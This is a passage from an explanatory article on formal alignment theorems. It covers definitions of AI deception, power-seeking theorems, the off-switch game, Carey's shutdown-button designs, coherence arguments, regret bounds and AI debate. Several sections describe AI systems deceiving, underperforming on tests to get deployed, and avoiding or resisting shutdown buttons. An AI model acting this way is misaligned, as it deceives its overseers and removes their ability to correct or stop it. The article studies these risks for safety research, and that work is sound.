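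The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. Such evidence can help distinguish a model with the wrong map from one with the wrong goal. Arghal and colleagues still think there is no established way to attribute goals to AI systems.

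Rajcic and Søgaard are more pessimistic about detecting goals from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to predict each network's task from its weights, but did no better than chance. They take this to mean that many different weights can serve the same goal. This is a problem for a universal goal detector, but it is weaker evidence against probes like Arghal and colleagues', which use one model's activity instead of comparing the weights of many.

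Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that watching a system in familiar conditions is not enough for the adaptation test. They assume that an AI chooses whatever its model of the world rates highest, and that this model is right about the effects of its actions in the conditions where people have observed the AI. In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, and 40% of its patients have good blood pressure. They ask what it would choose if another drug gave everyone good blood pressure.

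Under treatment 1, 40% of all patients have good blood pressure and do well, compared with 20% under treatment 0. Under either treatment, the observations don't show how another 60% would do if their blood pressure changed, so the AI might expect all of them to do well, or none. It could therefore rate treatment 1 anywhere from 0.4 to 1, and treatment 0 anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. These ranges overlap, so an observer can't tell which treatment it would choose. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out an action only when its best case is worse than another action's worst case. This happens more often when the new condition was already common in the data.

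The theorem matters for conjectures about shutdown because people mostly worry about what an AI will do in situations that haven't come up yet. The adaptation test fits this worry better than MEG, which describes behaviour only in the conditions where somebody measured it. But to check whether a real system passes the test, researchers have to change its environment or work out its model of the world.

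### Does deception require intention?

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues give a definition of deception that includes intention in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), a signaller S deceives a target T about a statement φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

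They define belief and intention by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to some other policy were the outcome guaranteed anyway.

Their example is a war game between S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and knows whether it is. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points for not being attacked, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S bluffs because it gets 2 points for defending and would get 1 for retreating.

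This bluff meets all three conditions. T holds back, just as it would if it had seen that S was strong. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and get 3 points, so it defends to prevent an attack. S also doesn't believe that it is strong. Because S defends whether it is strong or weak, it has no belief about its own strength under this definition, even though it can see how strong it is. The published example mistakenly checks that S does not believe it is *weak*, which is also true for the same reason.

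Other researchers define deception without requiring intention. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adapts a definition that the biologists Searcy and Nowicki wrote for animal signals, and requires the false signal to benefit the AI, because otherwise it would just be an error. *AI Deception* (2025) counts behaviour as deceptive if it produces false beliefs and leads to outcomes that serve the system's objectives. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) avoids mentioning intent because researchers don't know whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) gives a related reason from biology, which is that if deception required intention, animals incapable of intentions could never deceive, although deception seems common among animals. It describes an alternative by the philosopher Brian Skyrms,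 who counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically conveys misinformation, benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

Neither kind of definition is a stricter version of the other. A fixed program might report "tests passed" after every pass and after one in ten failures, because its training rewarded reports of success. If half of all tests pass, the report raises a user's estimate of a pass from 50% to 91%. A false report misleads the user and serves the program's training objective, so the program is deceptive under definitions that don't require intention. But a fixed program wouldn't change its reports if the user were certain to accept the code anyway, so it intends nothing. Ward and colleagues' definition also requires an agent in the sense of *Discovering Agents*, and the program isn't one, for the same reason that the lookup table isn't.

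In the war game, a weak S deceives T by Ward and colleagues' definition, but it conveys no misinformation if misinformation means a signal that moves the receiver's estimate away from the truth. S always defends, so T learns nothing from seeing it defend, and T's estimate of the probability that S is strong stays at 90%.

Which definition is better depends on what the conjecture is for. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) distinguishes passive deception, such as camouflage; conditioned deception, which may be all a dog's misleading trick is; and tactical deception. An AI that does badly on a test because it reasons that this will get it deployed is engaging in tactical deception. To prove something about that risk, a theorist needs a definition that includes intention or something like it. A developer who wants fewer misleading reports, whatever their cause,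 would do better with a definition that leaves intention out.

The intention-based definition is precise enough for a program to check. Sahbane and colleagues wrote one that tests a policy for deception in every possible starting situation, and used it during training to reject deceptive policies. In two small games, the training found the best honest policy. Checking every starting situation would probably be impossible in a realistic setting.

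### Asking a prover where definitions agree

Theorists can state a conjecture once for each rival definition, without committing to one, and ask a prover which versions are true. They can also ask when one definition implies another.

For example, MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating MEG in altered environments might correct its dependence on familiar conditions. The lookup table refutes the resulting conjecture that *if a system gets the maximum MEG in every environment, it adapts when the effects of its actions change*. The table always reaches the cheese with normal controls and always misses it with swapped controls, so it doesn't adapt. It still gets the maximum score of 0.693 in both cases, because MEG is as high for consistent failure as for consistent success.

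The conjecture becomes true if we give worse-than-random policies a negative score and include two environments with different best actions. A score of +0.693 in both means that the system always takes the best action in both, so its behaviour must change. The converse is still false, because a mouse that goes towards the cheese 60% of the time, however the controls work, adapts but scores only 0.020. MEG is therefore related to adaptation only with the negative scores, which looked like an optional correction in a footnote.

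This example needs only a few lines, but the same questions are much harder for systems that make many decisions or interact with other agents, where a prover could save a theorist a lot of time. A prover could also test claims about what all agents have in common. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes a condition that systems must meet under a range of plausible definitions of agency, without endorsing any one of them. A system must transform the information it receives irreversibly, and the transformation itself must be able to change over time. The lookup table's transformation never changes, so it fails this condition despite its perfect MEG. Anyone who treats a high MEG as sufficient for agency must therefore reject the condition.

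## Why were some proved alignment theorems later disputed?

Quinn Dougherty had worked with proof assistants for four years and tried to solve alignment four or five times since 2021 before writing *speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof*. The post calls formal verification for alignment "the trick that never works".

Engineers formally verify software by proving that a program meets its specification, an exact description of what the program should do. Dougherty thinks more harm comes from specifications that don't match the world than from programs that don't match their specifications. A proof rules out only the second problem, so a verified program can still do damage if its specification describes the world badly.

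A reader suggested using a proof assistant to write down the assumptions behind each alignment proposal. Dougherty replied that formalization starts when people admit their assumptions as premises, and that "formal methods do not second guess assumptions".

Another suggestion in the same discussion was to make a table with proposals as rows and their assumptions as columns. Researchers could then rank proposals by how well grounded their assumptions are. They would make progress by replacing a broad assumption, such as "models trained only to predict their data don't behave strategically", with one that is easier to defend.

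Dougherty also argued that a proof nobody understands is only evidence, so if an alien sent a one-gigabyte proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people shouldn't believe it just because a computer accepted the file. Volunteers could at least check Claude's proof against an agreed statement, which alignment theorists rarely have. In their long disputes about power-seeking, off switches and expected utility, critics mostly accept the proofs and dispute the theorems' assumptions.

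### Do most goals favour gaining power?

Many alignment researchers expect AI agents with very different goals to seek some of the same things as means to those goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined an agent that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Sceptics reply that those who worry about this are projecting human drives onto machines.

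Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to clarify the argument by proving that the tendency to seek power can come from the structure of an agent's environment, without any human-like drives. Alexander Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* explains the idea with a small game, modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). The agent can eat candy, which ends the game, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug.

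Suppose each of the three endings gets an independent random reward from the same continuous distribution. Each ending is then equally likely to be the best. If the agent cares only about how the game ends, eating candy is optimal one time in three and waiting two times in three.

The result depends on how patient the agent is. Let the waiting state have a random reward too, let all rewards be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the agent value each step γ times as much as the one before. After rescaling, candy is worth its own reward, and waiting is worth (1 − γ) times the waiting reward plus γ times the better of chocolate and hug. These average 1/2 and 2/3. Because candy's reward is uniform, the probability that waiting beats it is equal to waiting's average value:

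P(waiting is optimal) = (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6.

An agent that looks only one step ahead waits with probability one half, and this probability rises to two thirds as the agent becomes more patient.

Turner and colleagues define a state's POWER as roughly the best average reward an agent could get from that state on, averaged over many possible goals. In this game the candy state has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent has no choices left. The waiting state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two random rewards, so waiting counts as seeking power.

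The definitions alone don't guarantee that the move with more POWER is usually optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an environment in which one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the move with more POWER is optimal only one time in three. The theorems need extra conditions to rule out such cases.

Turner concedes in his post that independent, identically distributed rewards are unrealistic. Later versions of the theorems drop that assumption and instead count the ways to rearrange a fixed set of rewards. Suppose the rewards are 10, 5 and 0. They can be assigned to the three endings in six ways. Candy gets the 10 in two of them, and waiting is optimal in the other four. The proof uses the fact that swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate turns any arrangement that favours candy into one that favours waiting. Arrangements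 that favour candy can therefore never be a majority, whatever the three rewards are.

The same argument applies to shutdown if the model represents it as a single state the agent can never leave. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings available. For most rearrangements of any reward function, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will stay alive. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

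Other people soon used the theorems as evidence about real AI. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cited formal proofs of instrumental convergence and called the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong but the empirical evidence weak.

#### What the theorems assume about AI systems

The theorems describe optimal policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. No computer could work out the optimal policy for a world as complicated as ours. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expected their conclusions to apply to learned policies anyway, because researchers keep trying to bring those policies closer to the optimum.

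A more damaging objection is that the theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. During training, reward determines which behaviour the training process strengthens, but the trained network may pursue something else, or nothing in particular. Turner later agreed, and in May 2023 he added a note to the post calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results* reproduces a footnote from a later version of the paper that states the missing premise, which is that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. The footnote says this is roughly true in some cases, such as a chess program rewarded only for winning, and false in others.

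Counting the goals that favour waiting also doesn't show how likely developers are to choose one of them, because developers don't assign rewards at random. If they give candy the highest reward nine times out of ten, a patient agent will wait only one time in ten, although four of the six arrangements still favour waiting. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some arrangements may be more likely than others, and they agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, which may well be right, though the theorems don't prove it.

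The count also depends on how finely the modeller divides the endings. Suppose eating candy stands for shutdown, and the agent can put its workshop in any of three conditions beforehand. If the model treats these as three separate endings, three of the five endings are shutdown, and the probability that waiting is optimal falls from 2/3 to 2/5. MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score had a similar weakness, because it changed when a modeller split one action into two.

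#### A theorem without optimal agents

Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They consider any procedure with an adjustable setting and ask whether changing the setting can redirect the procedure's choices. In one of their examples, the setting is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the procedure picks A if the setting is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other setting turns a choice of A into a choice of B, so the procedure picks B for five of the six settings.

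If A is a small set of outcomes, such as those Pac-Man can still reach after dying, and B is a much larger set, then a procedure that people can retarget in this way ends up in B for most settings. The result covers optimal agents, some random ones and some that learn from experience, so it largely answers the objection about optimality.

It doesn't answer the objection about counting, because developers who always choose setting 1 always get A. The paper also gives an example of a procedure the theorem doesn't cover, a "stubborn" one that picks A whatever the setting. An agent that shut down on request whatever its task would be stubborn in this sense. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether such an agent is possible, which is what alignment researchers most want to know.

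Philosophers have since questioned how much the theorems predict. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) built a more abstract model and found at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. But we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing something about its goals. For instance, whether a shipping company or a laboratory gives an agent more power depends on what the agent wants to do with it. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

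Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to using these theorems as evidence that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. The candy game illustrates one gap, since it contains no people for the agent to disempower. Turner and colleagues admit that they do not formally understand when seeking POWER takes power from others.

A theorem that supports a warning about real AI systems would have to state something like this: *for most goals that a given training process is likely to produce, the trained agent will choose, from the plans it can find, one that leaves people with less control.* The published theorems use all rearrangements of a reward function in place of likely goals, and their main measure of power covers only the agent's own options. Nobody could prove the fuller statement today, because it needs a mathematical account of which goals training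 produces.

### Will an uncertain robot let people switch it off?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved a more hopeful result. Its robot has the goal of satisfying a particular human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The robot can take an action worth U to the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch.

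They first assume that the human is rational, meaning the human allows the action exactly when U is at least zero. Their first theorem is that, under this assumption, proposing the action is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be positive and could also be negative.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

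- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a perfect human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one.

The robot gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone only because the human knows something the robot doesn't. If the human decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth half of 2, which is 1, and the robot would do better to act.

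Real people fall somewhere between these extremes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4, which is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts without asking. A robot that is 90% sure the action is good will defer only to a human who errs less than 10% of the time, and a robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to anyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot certain of the human's preferences has a reason to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational.

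They don't think a robot should always defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

#### How people make mistakes

For less extreme cases, the paper assumes that the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The advantage of deferring is then

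Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

The first term is the benefit of the human's judgement. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and with π′, the rate at which the human becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises. The second term is the value that would be lost to corrections if they happened at random, where a correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess.

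The paper's main example of human error assumes that mistakes become much rarer as the stakes rise. This is optimistic about the people who will oversee advanced AI. They may be worst at judging unfamiliar plans with enormous consequences, where an off switch matters most.

Later papers relaxed some of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs about the action and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, consider several other limits on human rationality. They again find that a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. They also consider a penalty for communication. In the example above, if asking the human carried a penalty of 1, deferring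 would be worth 5 − 10e, and the robot would defer only at error rates up to 30%.

Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is too uncertain about what people want becomes less useful to them, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

#### A robot with a bug

All these calculations use the robot's own beliefs, which could be wrong. Suppose the robot in the example is mistakenly certain that the action is worth +10, and the human errs 1% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 9.9, so it acts. The true values are 2 for acting and 5.9 for deferring.

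Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines how such mistakes affect the argument. The off-switch game is an example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a kind of assistance game. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. The human knows the risky action's true value and advises the robot.

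One robot in ten has a programming error that flips a sign, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human advises. In 5% of all games this loses 50. Even if every other game earned the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

Carey then adds a shutdown button, which the human can press after the robot starts the risky action, and tries several ways of making it work.

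| Design | What the faulty robot does when the risky action is bad | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the button | Ignores the button | Negative |
| The robot has to obey, and can't avoid the button | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The robot has to obey, but can take a route that avoids the button | Avoids the button | Negative |
| The robot also gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as a working robot also does | 0 |
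| Shutting down pays as much as carrying on, and avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Shutting down pays as much as carrying on, and avoiding the button gains a little | Avoids the button | Negative |

The last two designs differ only in whether the robot loses or gains a little by avoiding the button. Carey points out that a gain is just as realistic, since a robot might find another use for the button's parts.

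None of this contradicts the earlier theorems, which assume that the robot correctly infers what the human wants. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" because people install such a button in case their other precautions fail. The theorems' assumption, Carey argues, requires one of those precautions, a correctly specified prior and reward function, to have worked.

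Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed errors in the robot's model as a topic for future work. In a follow-up, Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that the robot follow human suggestions for a fixed number of steps, then test whether its model predicts them accurately. Carey replies that a robot protected against some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has another kind.

According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Milli and colleagues regard a robot that ignores a mistaken shutdown command as a feature, while Carey regards it as a bug. The toddler example supports Milli and colleagues, and the sign error example supports Carey. Thorstad would allow for both by stating the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, since people may want the robot to behave differently in each. But the robot may have to judge which circumstances it is in. The robot with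 the sign error also calculates that the human is making a mistake, so it would judge its situation to be like that of the car with the toddler.

The original theorem would have been harder to misread if it had specified which beliefs it covers. A robot will defer to a rational human if it has the correct prior. People want an off switch to guarantee that the robot will defer whatever errors its programmers made, but Carey's example refutes that stronger claim. Carey suggests aiming for a guarantee between the two, such as one that holds as long as one small, verified module works.

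*Human Control* (2023) states its premises more fully. It proves that a robot of this type shuts down when it should if four conditions hold. Three of them are that the robot controls whether it shuts down, that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown, and that the robot knows everything the human has observed. This last condition will often fail, because people may want to stop a machine precisely when they have noticed something it hasn't.

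*The Oversight Game* (2025) shows how much the original off-switch game leaves out. It studies an AI that repeatedly chooses between acting alone and asking for oversight. This model reduces to the off-switch game only if the overseer's sole options are to approve the proposed action or switch the AI off, and no further rewards follow either outcome.

### Does a capable agent have to maximize expected utility?

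The robot in the off-switch game and the agent in *Corrigibility* both maximize expected utility. People often justify modelling advanced AI this way by claiming that any other kind of agent will end up hurting itself. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) describes the usual claim as being that "coherence theorems" prove an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some way and worse in none. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists.

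People most often have in mind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, whose continuity axiom went wrong in the Lean paper discussed earlier. Besides continuity and independence, the theorem assumes that an agent's preferences between lotteries are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Transitivity means that if it prefers p to q and q to r, it prefers p to r.

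The theorem contains no claim about losing money or following dominated strategies. If an agent violates an axiom, the theorem implies only that expected utility can't represent its preferences.

Money-pump arguments are meant to supply the missing step. Suppose an agent violates transitivity by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If it starts with A, it will pay a cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again and is three cents poorer. This assumes that somebody offers the trades and that the agent judges each one without considering the trades that follow.

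#### Gaps in an agent's preferences

Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. An agent might have no preference between two options without being indifferent. Consider three options for a factory robot:

- A: make ten parts and shut down today.
- A⁻: make nine parts and shut down today.
- B: make ten parts and shut down tomorrow.

The robot prefers A to A⁻, because ten parts are better than nine. Suppose it has no preference between B and either of the others. If it were indifferent between A and B, it would have to prefer B to A⁻. It doesn't, so its preferences have a gap between A and B.

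A money pump for this robot would begin with an offer of B in exchange for A. The robot has no preference between them, so it might accept. The next offer is A⁻ in exchange for B, and again it might accept. It would then have A⁻, which is worse than the A it could have kept.

But the robot doesn't have to accept both trades. Thornley answers that it can follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, it refuses to trade B for A⁻. The rule protects the robot from this money pump without filling the gap in its preferences.

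Some readers thought Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They use the term for any result showing that agents that avoid some self-defeating behaviour are coherent in some sense. A commenter on *there are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong, because the theorems Thornley discusses exist. The commenter also thought Thornley needed a stronger argument against completeness and had to rule out other ways of building Dutch books, which are sets of bets certain to lose money overall.

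The dispute about the name matters little for alignment, but the one about completeness matters a great deal. Much of the confusion comes from the word "liable", which doesn't say whether incomplete preferences *can* lead to dominated choices or *must*. A theorist could write the claim in at least three ways:

1. Some agent with incomplete preferences makes a dominated series of choices.
2. Every agent with incomplete preferences does so, if somebody offers it the right trades.
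3. Every agent with a gap like the factory robot's does so, if it has no memory of past options and accepts any trade it doesn't disprefer.

The example of the two trades shows that the first and third are true, and Thornley's rule refutes the second. An AI prover could settle all three very quickly. To apply these results to a future AI system, we would have to know whether it remembers the options it has turned down, and whether training would give it anything like Thornley's rule.

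Even a complete proof that capable agents maximize expected utility would not show what they maximize. LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page lists a post called "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior" by Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the power-seeking paper. As with the goal-directedness scores, if utility can depend on everything an agent does, even a robot that twitches at random is a perfect utility maximizer. The power-seeking theorems avoid this by assuming that rewards depend on states of the environment, and anyone applying the theorems to real AI would have to defend that assumption too.

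Completeness also matters for the switch-off problem. In the earlier button example, the agent accepted a reward of 9 instead of 10 so that nobody could press the button. It was willing to give up some reward to interfere because it weighs early and late shutdown against each other. If an agent had no preference between shutting down early and shutting down late, and small changes in reward didn't give it one, the same calculation would no longer show that it interferes. If the coherence argument were sound, no capable agent could stay that way, and theorists would have little reason to look for such an agent.

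## What does an asymptotic guarantee say about a real system?

A theorem with sound assumptions can still give us little information about a real AI system, because it may describe only what happens eventually. Suppose an AI receives a series of shutdown requests, and let r(T) be the fraction of the first T requests that it ignores. A theorist might try to prove that r(T) tends to zero, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a number N such that r(T) < ε whenever T ≥ N. This would be an asymptotic guarantee, which is a result about what happens as time, size or resources grow without limit.

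Suppose a theorem guarantees that the share of requests an AI ignores tends to zero. This means that for any percentage above zero, there is a number N such that the share ignored stays below that percentage after N requests. The proof needn't give a value for N. An AI that ignores its first trillion requests and obeys all later ones satisfies the guarantee, and so does an AI that ignores requests number 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever. A finite bound gives a number for a system of a stated size after a stated time, such as "after a million requests, the AI has ignored at most 1% of them".

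Theorists often prove asymptotic results because they are easier to prove and depend on fewer details. The exact number of steps an algorithm takes depends on the computer and on how the code is written, but how that number grows with the input size n usually doesn't. Computer scientists therefore leave out the constant and write O(n²) for "at most some constant times n², once n is large enough".

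A result from October 2026 shows how much this notation can hide. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes O(n²) steps, and decades of research had improved on this only by factors that grow like powers of log n. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm that takes O(n^1.9992) steps. Claude discovered the algorithm and checked the paper's main results in Lean.

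For a billion numbers, n² is only 1.7% larger than n^1.9992. If both methods had the same constant factor, the new one would halve the work only when n reached about 10³⁷⁶, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the new constants "enormous" and the algorithms "potentially impractical". If the new constant were just ten times the old one, the new method would be slower for every n below 10¹²⁵⁰. The simplest version of their core theorem, which is about multiplying long, thin tables of numbers, applies only to tables with at least 4¹⁸ (about 69 billion) rows.

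### Good beliefs in the limit

Standard probability theory requires a reasoner to be as sure of every theorem as of 1 + 1 = 2, so it doesn't allow uncertainty about unproved mathematical statements. Logical induction does, and nearly all its guarantees are asymptotic.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises those probabilities each day, while a slower process lists proved theorems. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

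Many good properties follow from this one condition. For example, every price converges. If a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share below 40 cents and sell it above 60, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The prices are also consistent in the limit, so a statement never ends up more probable than something it implies. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) takes these two results as evidence that a logical inductor approximates a set of beliefs consistent with its axioms.

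The condition rules out only unlimited profits, so it allows huge finite ones. Someone could replace the prices for the first million days with nonsense, and the result would still be a logical inductor. Consistency in the limit is just as weak, since a reasoner could be certain both that a program outputs 0 and that it outputs 1 until the reasoner manages to run it. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this problem and prove further results about learning such patterns early, but those results are also asymptotic, "with poor convergence bounds".

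An AI prover can't supply the missing rate for all statements at once. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function returns, for every provable statement and every margin ε, a day after which the statement's price stays above 1 − ε.

Suppose such a function existed. To find out whether a statement is provable, we could search for a proof while checking the statement's price against the function's deadlines. If the price was ever too low after a deadline, the statement couldn't be provable. Either the search or the check would always finish, because the price of an unprovable statement settles somewhere below 1. We could then decide for every statement whether it is provable, which no program can do once the axioms are strong enough to describe computer programs.

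This doesn't rule out a rate for some narrower family of statements. Garrabrant and colleagues also leave open how a logical inductor's running time trades off against how quickly its prices settle.

### Regret

Vanessa Kosoy's research programme builds on learning theory, which more often provides rates. It measures an agent by its regret, which is roughly how much more reward the agent would have earned by following the best policy from the start. A typical theorem shows that the average regret after T steps is at most C/√T, for some constant C.

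Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and C is 1,000. The bound guarantees an average regret below 0.01 only once √T exceeds 100,000, so the agent needs more than 10¹⁰ steps. At one step per second, that takes about 317 years. For the first million steps, the bound is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out, because it is at least 1 and no agent can lose more than 1 per step.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves bounds of this kind under more realistic assumptions. Most earlier theorems assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes its environment exactly, a condition that an agent in the physical world cannot realistically expect to meet. Appel and Kosoy let each hypothesis describe the environment only partly. For example, a household robot's hypothesis could make precise predictions about objects but allow a range of possibilities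 for how people will behave. They measure regret against the reward the agent could have guaranteed itself if it had known which hypothesis was true.

For an environment with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, their bound on total regret is H√(S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the reward per step is between 0 and 1, total regret can't exceed HT, so the bound is vacuous until T exceeds S³A. An environment with 1,000 states and ten actions is tiny compared with the real world, but its threshold is already 10¹⁰ episodes.

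Appel and Kosoy's bound improves on an earlier one, H²(SAT²)^(1/3), because it grows more slowly with T. But if episodes in the same small world last ten steps, the earlier bound is better until about 10¹⁶ episodes. Appel and Kosoy also note that their algorithm is not computationally efficient. The bound covers only the number of episodes the agent needs, not the amount of computing in each one.

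A bound on average regret also allows individual disasters. An average regret of 0.01 over 10¹⁰ steps is a total regret of 100 million, and the bound doesn't restrict how that total is spread across the steps. AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the institute's research agenda, likewise objects that an average-case regret bound still allows single errors.

A single mistake can cause a permanent loss. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, the other leads to a reward of 0 forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. Whatever rule it follows, there is an arrangement of the doors for which it chooses wrongly with probability at least 1/2. In that arrangement, its expected average regret is at least 1/2, however long it runs.

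Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls such mistakes traps and explains that they prevent any algorithm from making average regret vanish in every environment. Most theorems about reinforcement learning therefore assume either that no mistake is fatal or that plenty of fatal mistakes are acceptable during training. Appel and Kosoy's episodes avoid the problem because each one starts afresh. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* instead lets the agent ask for help, so an agent facing the doors could ask somebody about them instead of gambling. The paper proves a regret bound for this setting when there are finitely many possible environments, each with finitely many states.

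### Debate

Theorists studying AI debate went from an idealized result in 2018 to a numerical bound by 2026. In a debate, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. They proved that if both sides play perfectly, a debate with a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

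Suppose Alice and Bob are debating before a judge, and Alice states how many primes there are below a billion. She must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, and Alice splits it in the same way. After about 30 halvings, the range contains a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any problem debate can settle, the number of places in the debate the judge must check grows only logarithmically with the problem's size.

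The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues describe its connection to real debates as an analogy. Later experiments exposed a problem with debaters whose computing power is limited, called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, but Alice claims that x is prime. A quick test shows Bob that this is false. Alice then splits the claim into many smaller ones, each stating that x has no factor in a certain range. Bob knows that one of them is false, but he would have to factor x to find out which, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

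*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice splits the question into q smaller claims, and Bob assigns each a probability. Alice then picks a claim and argues that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They continue for d rounds, until a human judges the last claim. If neither of them can locate the false claim, Bob can lower every probability slightly, and Alice gains nothing by picking any one claim.

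They prove that Alice will answer more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, under several assumptions:

- Alice can keep splitting questions into q parts, where q doesn't grow with the length of the question.
- Some strategy available to Alice answers all the resulting claims correctly.
- The argument is stable. If each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ.
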